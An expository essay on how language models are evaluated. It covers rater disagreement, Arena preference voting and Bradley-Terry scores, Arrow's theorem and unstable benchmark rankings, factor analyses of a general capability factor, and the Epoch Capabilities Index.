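Conscientious raters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students rated thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately. Their agreement was at most about 0.27 on any of these, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four students are a small sample, but the result suggests that low agreement on open questions need not come from carelessness. Zhao and colleagues do not consider such votes worthless, because an even split may mean that two models are about equally good.

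Defenders of averaging reply that individual errors cancel out with enough votes, which is nearly right for random errors but not for errors that many voters share. If a fifth of voters clicked at random, a true lead of 200 points would shrink to about 154, but the better model would still be ahead. If most people overrate fluent answers, ten million votes will give a very precise score that still overrates fluent models. Ghafouri and colleagues found one such one-sided pattern in ratings of how harmful a prompt was, where the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale.

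Economists have long had to judge answers without a true value to compare them with, for example when they ask households what cleaner rivers are worth to them. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) describes how they check whether people are less willing to buy as the price rises and whether they would pay more for a larger improvement. The paper applies these tests to language models' survey answers, but the same approach would work for human votes. A voter's choice should stay the same if the two answers swap positions on the screen, or if the voter judges them again two weeks later. *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, had its early raters judge the same answers again after at least two weeks, and reports that their preferences were stable. Alexander and Kling stress that answers can be coherent enough to pass such tests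 and still be wrong.

### Rigour and intuitive quality

People who use a model for a few weeks form a sense of how good it is, which includes its tone, judgement and many other things that no benchmark scores. However, they cannot repeat the experience under the same conditions or easily compare it with anyone else's. A fixed test can be run again by anyone on another model, but it covers only what its designers put in.

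Social scientists know this as a conflict between realism and control. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) takes its account of the conflict from the psychologist Joseph McGrath. Watching people in their own workplace is the most realistic way to study them. An experiment gives the researcher more control but intrudes on the situation, and a survey takes people out of it altogether. McGrath added that realism sometimes also conflicts with how far results carry over to other settings.

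Many practitioners trust their own experience with models. The programmer Simon Willison calls Arena the home of "vibes-based evaluation", but Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that its ranking did not match his own impressions: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, stood 20th. He was interested in a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to rank models by how much customers use them through OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models. These customers have real work to do and money at stake. However, their choices also depend on price, and Willison warned that one very large customer could move the ranking.

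Willison's experience is common. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. 82% had tested models informally on their own tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Yet when asked how they judged a model's answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. Informal testers, like benchmark designers, mostly look for correctness, but they test it on their own problems.

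Ehud Reiter, a specialist in natural-language generation, distrusts most leaderboards, but in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* he makes a partial exception for Arena, which he considers well designed and a measure of something people care about. He objects to the way large developers exploit it, and he wants academics to pay more attention to a model's effects in the real world. Those effects would be a different kind of evidence from test scores or preferences. For a model that drafts emails, Elangovan and colleagues suggest measuring how long people spend on their emails when they use it.

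Arena's founders tried to combine realistic questions from the public with controlled voting conditions. They acknowledged in 2024 that their visitors were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers, that chat on a website might not resemble professional use, and that they were measuring helpfulness, not safety. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are much harsher in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, where they hold that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. In the mathematics votes, people chose the right answer about three times in four. This counts against the strong form of the claim, though the claim fits the remaining quarter of votes better.

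### How much of the trade-off is a matter of cost

Money would remove some of the difficulty. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) says that trained experts could in principle judge whether answers are correct, but that this is too slow and expensive at scale. At four minutes a contest, experts would need about 16,000 hours, or eight working years, to repeat the roughly 243,000 votes in Arena's early data, and more than 2,500 working years to repeat the 82 million it has since reported. Checking a random sample of a few thousand votes would be enough, though, to show how often voters go wrong and on which kinds of question. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists other improvements that mainly take time and effort, including standard criteria, training raters on reference examples, and running a pilot before the main study.

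Researchers can also check a simple test against a more realistic one that takes more resources. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that software engineers try a design on a simple mathematical model, then on simulators, then on recorded real traffic, and finally on a small part of the live system. Each stage is closer to reality but takes more resources. For chatbots, the sequence might run from a fixed test to expert ratings to a trial at work. *DSArena* (2026), a voting site for data analysis, records voters' reasons alongside objective measures of how each model's analysis ran.

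A larger budget wouldn't resolve other parts of the conflict. If everyone judges the same questions, the test no longer shows what people would have asked, but if they bring their own, different models face different questions. A question also can't be both new and identical to last year's, though organisers can repeat the procedure by drawing new questions from the same source.

Spending more also cannot settle whose needs should define quality. Itzhak and colleagues had language models judge answers to programming problems as four imaginary users would. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 91% of comparisons for an advanced developer, but in only 3% for a beginner, 1% for an intermediate learner and 8% for an AI researcher. The average is about 26%, which describes none of the four. GPT-5.1 tended to give concise solutions, while the smaller model explained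 at length like a tutor. When the researchers rewrote the problems as a beginner might have put them, GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose from 3% to 77%, whereas neutral rewording raised it only to 6%. People who checked a sample of the judgements mostly agreed with the language models on the original problems. On the rewritten problems, agreement was low and the sample was small, so the size of that shift is uncertain.

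If there is no single right average, users could choose their own. Jung and colleagues built a website for this from 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics within broader categories. Users select the relevant topics, give more weight to some, read sample prompts and see how the ranking changes. The choice of topics can change a model's rank a great deal. For example, the model minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics. Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried using the site to choose a model. One, interested in mathematics teaching, left out advanced topics that the intended students would never encounter. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it was based on so few votes.

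Small samples are a general problem for personal rankings. If those votes were spread evenly, each narrow topic would have about 340 contests and each model would appear in about 13 of them, far too few to separate models of similar quality. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose categories that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A user who selects only mathematics still gets a ranking from voters who failed to pick the correct answer in about a quarter of the contests that had only one. For questions like these, Jung and colleagues suggest letting users of future versions replace the votes with a measure of correctness.

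## What is lost when scores or votes become one ranking

Jung and colleagues built a website where users decide how much each topic counts, and different choices produce different rankings from the same votes. Benchmark designers make a similar choice whenever they reduce several test scores to one number. Suppose one model scores 90 on a mathematics test and 50 on a writing test, while a second scores 80 and 58. If both tests count equally, the first model wins by 70 to 69. If writing counts double, the second wins by 65.3 to 63.3. The second model leads whenever writing carries more than five-ninths of the weight. The right weighting depends on what someone wants the model for, so it can't be determined from the scores alone.

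Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because a test with widely spread scores has more influence on the average. Suppose the mathematics test consists of yes-or-no questions, and somebody replaces half the answer key with coin flips. Both models get about half of those questions right, so the first model's score falls from 90 to 70 and the second's from 80 to 65. The first model still leads in mathematics, but by half as much, and the second now has the higher average, 61.5 to 60. Statisticians can instead derive weights from the correlations between test scores, but that raises the question of whether the tests share a common factor.

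### Majorities that run in a circle

A designer who doesn't want to compare points on different tests can keep only the order of the models on each test and let the majority decide. With three models and three tests, this can go wrong:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A | B | C |
| Coding | B | C | A |
| Writing | C | A | B |

Suppose model A beats model B in mathematics and writing, B beats model C in mathematics and coding, and C beats A in coding and writing. Whichever model is ranked first, another beats it on two of the three tests. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785.

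*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports such circles in real results. It uses HELM's records for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and treats accuracy, speed and brevity as three voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, with 65% against 49% for Qwen1.5 and 40% for GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-4 the slowest. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers and Qwen1.5 the longest. So GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A search through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

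That figure makes circles seem more common than they are. Majority voting gave a consistent order in about 94% of almost 200,000 combinations of subject, models and measures, compared with 67% for random rankings. The share was 81% with one measure each of accuracy, speed and length. It was 100% with three measures of accuracy, because those were nearly identical, differing only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allowed in an answer.

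### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem for benchmarks, with models as the candidates and tests as the voters. Suppose there are at least three models, and the rule uses only their order on each test. A designer might reasonably want four things:

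- The rule gives a consistent overall order, without circles, whatever the orders on the separate tests.
- A model that comes out ahead of another on every test is also ahead overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each test, and not on which other models took part.
- No single test decides every comparison regardless of the rest.

Arrow showed that no rule can satisfy all four conditions. Majority comparison fails the first because it can rank models in a circle. The usual way to avoid circles is to add up each model's ranks across all the tests or, equivalently, to calculate how often it beats the other models, as HELM does. This always gives a consistent order but fails the third condition, because the order of two models can depend on which other models are included.

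Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 and finished last overall. But it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5. Claude fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, though the results of all three were unchanged. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

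Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks that average scores, because an average uses the size of each gap as well as the order. Adding Llama 2 to the comparison would not change the average of 90 and 50. But the designer still has to choose weights, because averaging assumes that a point in mathematics is worth some fixed number of points in writing.

The theorem also allows exceptions, because its first condition covers every conceivable set of rankings, and real tests may never produce the troublesome ones. For example, suppose the models can be lined up from small to large, and on each measure one size scores best, with results getting worse in both directions from there. If the number of measures is odd and there are no ties, majority comparison then cannot produce a circular ranking, and it also satisfies the other three conditions. Gordienko and colleagues looked for such a line-up,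 by size or anything else, in 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 41% of them, they found one for every MMLU subject.

### Variety makes a ranking less stable

Zhang and Hardt measured how easily existing rankings change, using seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. They first calculated how much the order of the models differs between the tests in each benchmark, on a scale from 0 for identical orders to 1 for orders that look random. They then searched for the change that would alter the overall ranking most without altering the order on any test. For averages, they mixed random answers into the answer keys, as in the coin-flip example. For ranks, they started with the top fifth of the models and added some of the weaker ones.

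Rankings changed more easily on benchmarks with more varied tests. The correlation between disagreement among a benchmark's tests and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that combine ranks. OpenLLM, a leaderboard whose six tests range from common sense to mathematics, scored 0.82 for disagreement, and the worst change reversed 54% of its pairs. SuperGLUE, whose tests resemble one another, scored 0.13, and 12% of its pairs reversed. A benchmark that repeated one test a hundred times would be perfectly stable but would measure no more than that test does.

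The figures for averages are worst cases. The search could randomise nearly all of a test's answer key, which almost removes the test from the average. When at least half of every key had to stay unchanged, the share of reversed pairs on OpenLLM fell from 54% to 13%. Some of the relationship is also arithmetic, because if every test put the models in the same order, no choice of weights could change that order. So when a designer adds varied tests to support a broader claim, the overall ranking will probably depend more on how the tests are combined. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024) is a free software package for making both measurements on other benchmarks.

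### How a third candidate can change the winner of a vote

Arena's voters compare two models at a time rather than ranking them all, but Arena's scores are closely related to an election rule called the Borda count. Under that rule, each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it.

When a ranking is based on points, adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others. Suppose three of five voters prefer A to B, so A wins. Then C joins, and each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. The first three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. B now wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and C with 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and A would still win a vote between the two.

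Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry scores put candidates in the same order as the Borda count, provided that there are unlimited votes and every pair meets equally often. The reason is that the best-fitting scores make each model's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. With equal numbers of votes on every pair, each model *i* must satisfy

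sum over all opponents *j* of P(*i* beats *j*) = sum over all opponents *j* of the share of votes *i* won against *j*

The left side increases with *i*'s score, so a model with more total wins must have a higher score. A model's total wins equal its Borda points, because someone who ranks B above two other models would vote for B against each of them.

If each of the five voters judges every pair, A wins 6 of its 10 contests, B wins 7 and C wins 2. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes puts B about 53 points ahead of A on Arena's scale, which means B should win 58% of the votes between them, but B wins only 40%. Arena doesn't draw every pair equally often, but it weights the votes to correct for that, so the connection with the Borda count should hold approximately there too.

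None of this could happen if votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, because each model's lead over another would then show up consistently against every opponent. In the example, voters are divided over A, with three putting it first and two putting it last. As a result, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out, even votes between two other models can change A's rank. The paper also shows how a developer could exploit this.

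Removing a model can also reorder the others. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, took 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and deleted one model along with its 6.2% of the votes. Of the remaining models, 28 changed places, one by ten. However, they chose the model whose removal they expected to disturb the ranking most, and many scores in that dataset were close together. Reversing just three well-chosen votes would have changed which model ranked first. Some of the movement therefore probably comes from near-ties that would shift with any new set of votes, rather than from the Borda effect.

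### Voters who want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the recorded data "hidden context", such as who the voter is or what they took "better" to mean. They were studying how developers train models on human ratings, but that training uses the same Bradley-Terry fit.

They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, US financial aid for low-income students. Most of the users are well off and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose that out of 100 students, 80 lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 gain 50 units each. Mentioning it would do 1,000 units of good and 80 units of harm, but would lose a vote by 80 to 20.

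More votes wouldn't help, because each one records only which answer a person preferred, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone. They also proved that Bradley-Terry scores do give that ranking if the hidden differences affect every option in the same way, like random noise of equal size. They don't think average benefit is always the better guide, since a system that gives great weight to intense preferences could end up serving a small group with extreme ones.

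Votes on pairs can also hide whether voters form separate camps. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary electorates choosing among six models, A to F. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. In both, the alphabetically earlier model wins every pairing by 60 to 40, so both produce the same Bradley-Terry ranking, from A to F. The top three models include everyone's favourite in the second electorate, but in the first they are the three that the minority likes least, and the minority's favourite is ranked last.

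Haghtalab and colleagues detect such cases with a condition from the theory of elections called local stability. A list of the top *k* models fails this condition if more than 1/*k* of users prefer one unlisted model to every model on the list. In the divided electorate, the top three fail because 40% of people, more than the limit of a third, prefer F to all of them.

They tested this in a simulation based on Arena's data for 20 leading models. They treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users, gave the group that category's ranking, and varied how much individuals differed from their group. When individuals differed little, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both failed the condition. With more variation, only the top five failed, and with a great deal, neither did. Two alternative methods they designed passed every time.

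The simulation shows that differences between prompt categories are large enough to cause this problem if people's tastes follow those categories as closely as they do in the simulation. It doesn't show that Arena's real voters are divided in this way. Arena also couldn't simply apply the alternative methods to the votes it already has, because they need several comparisons from each user, and the site has to choose the later pairs based on the earlier answers.

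### Near-copies of the same model

Companies often release a model version that closely resembles the last, and customers want to know whether it is better. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether one score per model gives the right odds in these cases. They expected it to fail because of an argument the economist Gérard Debreu made in 1960. People who choose between two recordings of the same piece of music compare the few details that differ, so the better recording wins quite consistently. A choice between either recording and something unlike both depends more on taste. A single score for each option can't represent both situations.

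The study used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, the researchers labelled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from the same generation, two other models from one company, or unrelated. They then estimated how decisive the votes in each group were compared with votes on unrelated models. Leaving out ties, votes between versions were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, compared with 1.26 times for sizes and 1.12 times for other models from one company. At 1.37, a 100-point lead has the effect of a 137-point lead, so the stronger version wins about 69% of the votes instead of 64%.

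For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decided votes, while their results against shared opponents implied that it would win 60.3%. For unrelated models, results against shared opponents predicted the direct votes almost perfectly on average. This suggests that reversals as stark as the one with five voters are not typical of Arena, although an average can hide individual cases.

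Voters also declared ties more often between versions (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). But when they did pick a winner between versions, they agreed more about which one it was. A newer set of about 136,000 votes suggested the same pattern, though it was too small to give precise figures.

The cause is less certain. Pairs whose answers were more alike in wording or formatting also tended to get more decisive votes, which fits Debreu's argument. But the same pattern could appear if voters differ in how much they like features that related models share. Bakshi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

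The practical error is modest. When tested on votes not used to calculate them, ordinary scores left the odds between related models, including more distant pairs, about 9% too close to even on a logarithmic scale. If the scores predict that a model will win 60% of the time, the true figure would be about 61%. A correction with six extra parameters roughly halved the error, but the researchers could not establish that it makes the predicted odds more accurate for newly released models.

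The correction barely changed the leaderboard. The corrected order had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original, scores moved by an average of 2.2 points, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so errors in the rest had little effect on the order. Readers can ignore this problem if they only want to know roughly where a model stands among all the others, but it matters to a developer measuring how much a new version improves on the old one.

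### Choosing a model in practice

Many comparisons don't depend on how scores are combined. A model that is ahead on every relevant test will be ahead in any weighted average, whichever other models are included. When the tests disagree, a buyer can calculate the weight at which the leader changes, such as the five-ninths for writing, and check whether the weight that suits their own needs is clearly above or below it. They can't do this if the benchmark publishes only an overall score.

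Gordienko and colleagues recommend accepting a partial answer when the measures don't support a full ranking. Even if majority comparisons form a cycle, one model may still beat every other. If none does, the designer can report the smallest group of models that all beat everything outside the group, and let users choose among them according to their priorities. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests. Majority comparison gave a consistent order on 40 of them, and on another 21, one model beat all the others. On 18 of the remaining 19, the method still produced a shortlist.

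Direct votes, if there are enough, are the best evidence for choosing between two models. A third model can't reverse their result, as C did with the five voters, and they avoid the error that affects near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues estimate from simulations that about 260 decided votes between two related models are enough to measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents leave an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many there are, so a developer with several hundred direct votes gets a better estimate by counting those than by subtracting one leaderboard score from another.

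## Whether benchmark scores share one general factor

The choice of weights matters less when tests rank models in a similar order, and most do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, compared more than a dozen benchmarks, any two of which had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73 across all pairs. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and only somewhat lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds.

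These figures are a serious objection to the view that one score is weak evidence of general capability. If models that do well in mathematics also do well in coding, law and reading, a mathematics score is evidence about all of them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Researchers have since applied methods developed from his work to language models.

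### Factors and components

Suppose many models take five tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.64. Factor analysis accounts for this by splitting each score into two parts. One part comes from a factor, a hidden quantity that all five tests share. The other part is specific to that test and includes any special skill it needs as well as measurement error, such as faulty questions or an answer format that some models handle badly. In this example, each test has a correlation of 0.8 with the factor, called its loading. Squaring the loading gives the factor's share of the variance in that test's scores (their average squared distance from the mean), which is 64%. The test-specific part accounts for the other 36%.

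Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that this method treats all variance as shared and has no separate term for error. Quirks of individual benchmarks therefore affect the components.

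On the same five tests, the first principal component accounts for 71% of the variance and the factor for 64%. If the tests had nothing in common, a factor analysis of enough models would show no shared variance, but the first component would still account for at least 20%, because it is the largest of five components that together account for all the variance. To decide how many factors or components to keep, researchers often run the same calculation on random data and keep only those larger than chance would produce.

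### One factor or several

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) is the largest of the early studies. It took the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Every pair of its 12 tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking a wide range of mental tests. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Looser rules for removing near-copies, which kept 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave much the same results.

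Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematical knowledge, subject knowledge, and reading and writing. The model with those four failed because it fit the data only if some quantities had negative variance, which is impossible. They settled on a model with a general factor and a weaker one that combined reading with subject knowledge. The data therefore supported a general factor more clearly than they supported the separate abilities the tests were meant to measure.

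The tests were also rather alike, as nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and none involved shapes or space. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor, but they doubt that it explains the whole factor, because even purely verbal tests correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Long tests also produce higher correlations because chance affects them less, and some of these tests had thousands of questions. Among the six shortest, the average correlation was 0.63.

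*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger factor in newer data. Across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had found three factors rather than one, using 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks. The factors were comprehension, with 33% of the variance; language modelling, or predicting the next word of a text, with 31%; and reasoning, with 17%. Models that were better at comprehension also tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.51) and at language modelling (0.43). Correlated factors can share a general factor, as in the usual theories of human intelligence, so this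 result is partly compatible with a single general factor.

The language-modelling factor does seem to be separate from the others. Developers often give models extra training in following instructions, and models with that training did better on the reasoning factor but worse on language modelling. Most later studies couldn't have found this split because they left out tests of plain next-word prediction. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the scores poorly. A second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks similarly.

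### The "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to a more varied set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. They include tests of software engineering, computer use, video and research mathematics. The first component captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark contributed positively to it.

The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or carrying out office tasks, relative to their overall level, and poor at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The analyst couldn't name this mixture until a colleague recognized it as Claude. The five highest-scoring models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest came from OpenAI. The pattern matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents,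 which makes it more believable than the statistics alone would.

Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. These estimates could make the scores look more orderly than they are, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Progress over time

Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, and this alone makes scores on different tests rise together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to separate this effect from a general factor. Of the 39 models in the data, released from 2019 to 2025, 19 had scores on all five main tests: MMLU, GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, the coding test HumanEval and the science test GPQA Diamond. The first component captured 90% of the variance in scores, and it still captured 77% after he subtracted the average improvement over time from each test. So even among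 models of similar age, those that did better on one test usually did better on the others.

The fall in Krakauer's title comes from dividing the models by release date, using four of the tests:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer takes this as a sign that laboratories began to specialise, particularly once they introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last figure can't support that conclusion. In an appendix, he shuffled the scores thousands of times to remove any real relation between the tests. With seven models and four tests, one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more. Chance has an even larger effect with the four models in the last period, and he acknowledges that nobody can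 test the result for that period. The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, has better support, but a different choice of seven or eight models might have removed it.

He also reports trade-offs beneath the general component, but his method produces them almost by itself. After he subtracted the component from the five tests, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. What remains for each model must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on another. If the remainders are equally spread on all five tests, the average correlation is −0.25.

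### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factors | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factors | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factors | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Components | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | Components | About 50% |

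This table doesn't show whether the general factor is getting stronger or weaker. Part of the difference between the figures comes from the method. With an average correlation of 0.73 among 12 tests, the first principal component would capture at least 75% of the variance, so the same data that gave Ilić and Gignac 66% would have given a higher figure by Krakauer's method. The choice of tests matters too. Krakauer's five cover mathematics, code and exam knowledge, while Epoch's include video and computer games, and its share of variance explained is much lower. The choice of models can matter even more.

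### A narrower range of models

In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words, because older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Within one class, where the children are about the same age, the correlation almost disappears. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it affects anyone who uses a benchmark to choose between the best models.

Suppose general ability varies among all models with a standard deviation of 1. A test score is this ability plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.75. The noise is everything else in the score, including any special skill the test needs. The variance of the scores is 1² + 0.75² = 1.5625, so their standard deviation is √1.5625 = 1.25, and the correlation between score and ability is 1/1.25 = 0.80.

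Now take only the frontier models, the most capable ones available, and suppose that their ability varies by just 0.25. The test is the same and so is the noise. The variance of the scores is now 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625, their standard deviation is about 0.79, and the correlation falls to 0.25/0.79, or about 0.32. Other figures fall with it:

| | All models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one test with ability | 0.80 | 0.32 |
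| Correlation between two such tests | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| First component of five such tests | 71% | 28% |
| Chance that a test ranks two random models correctly | 80% | 60% |

The last row assumes that ability and noise both follow a bell curve. The tests are the same in both columns, and the same general ability affects every score. A researcher who studied only frontier models could easily conclude that this general ability had disappeared.

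Real benchmarks differ in the range of models they cover. Epoch AI points out that one measure in its collection covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024. High correlations across the wider range don't show how well a test separates this month's two leading models.

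### Model size and the structured capabilities model

Model size may produce part of the general factor, because models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to do better on most tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters.

*Quantifying construct validity* (February 2026) goes further and argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. It uses the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after the author subtracted the score predicted from size alone on each task, so size accounts for some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

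To deal with this, the thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size influences several hidden capabilities, and these influence its scores, with room for error on each task. It uses S-shaped curves instead of the straight lines of ordinary factor analysis, because a score can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%. Ordinary factor analysis had given one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, but the new model gave three sizeable ones, with 41%, 36% and 14%. The thesis concludes that the general factor was an illusion. Of the three new factors, the first had most to do with simple tasks such as counting objects, the second with sarcasm and everyday causes, and the third with keeping track of a situation over several steps.

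Its own results suggest otherwise. A version with the S-shaped curves but without size divided the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curves broke up the dominant factor, not the addition of size. Dividing the variance among several factors also doesn't rule out a general one, since the factors may be correlated, as they were for Burnell and colleagues.

The model is also meant to predict scores. The author left out each task in turn and used the lower 80% of its scores to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods did far better than size alone, a clearer result that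 would be surprising if size were the only common element in benchmark scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI relies on the general factor to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average would not work, because few models have taken all the tests and new tests keep replacing old ones. Tests also can't separate the best models once they are saturated, or the weakest models if they are very hard.

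Epoch AI therefore gives each model a capability *c*, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*. It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

This resembles the Bradley-Terry formula behind Arena's scores, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model should score 73% when its capability is 10 points above the difficulty, 88% at 20 points above, and 98% at 40 points above. The last few percentage points on an easy benchmark can therefore reflect a large difference in capability.

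Epoch then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the recorded scores. Two models with no test in common can still get comparable numbers if other models have taken tests from both sets. As with Arena, only differences between scores have meaning, so Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version of the method. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says this version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

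The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November 2026.

Small gaps on this scale deserve little weight. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, a lead equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, so the estimate for one model can change by as much as the gap between these two models.

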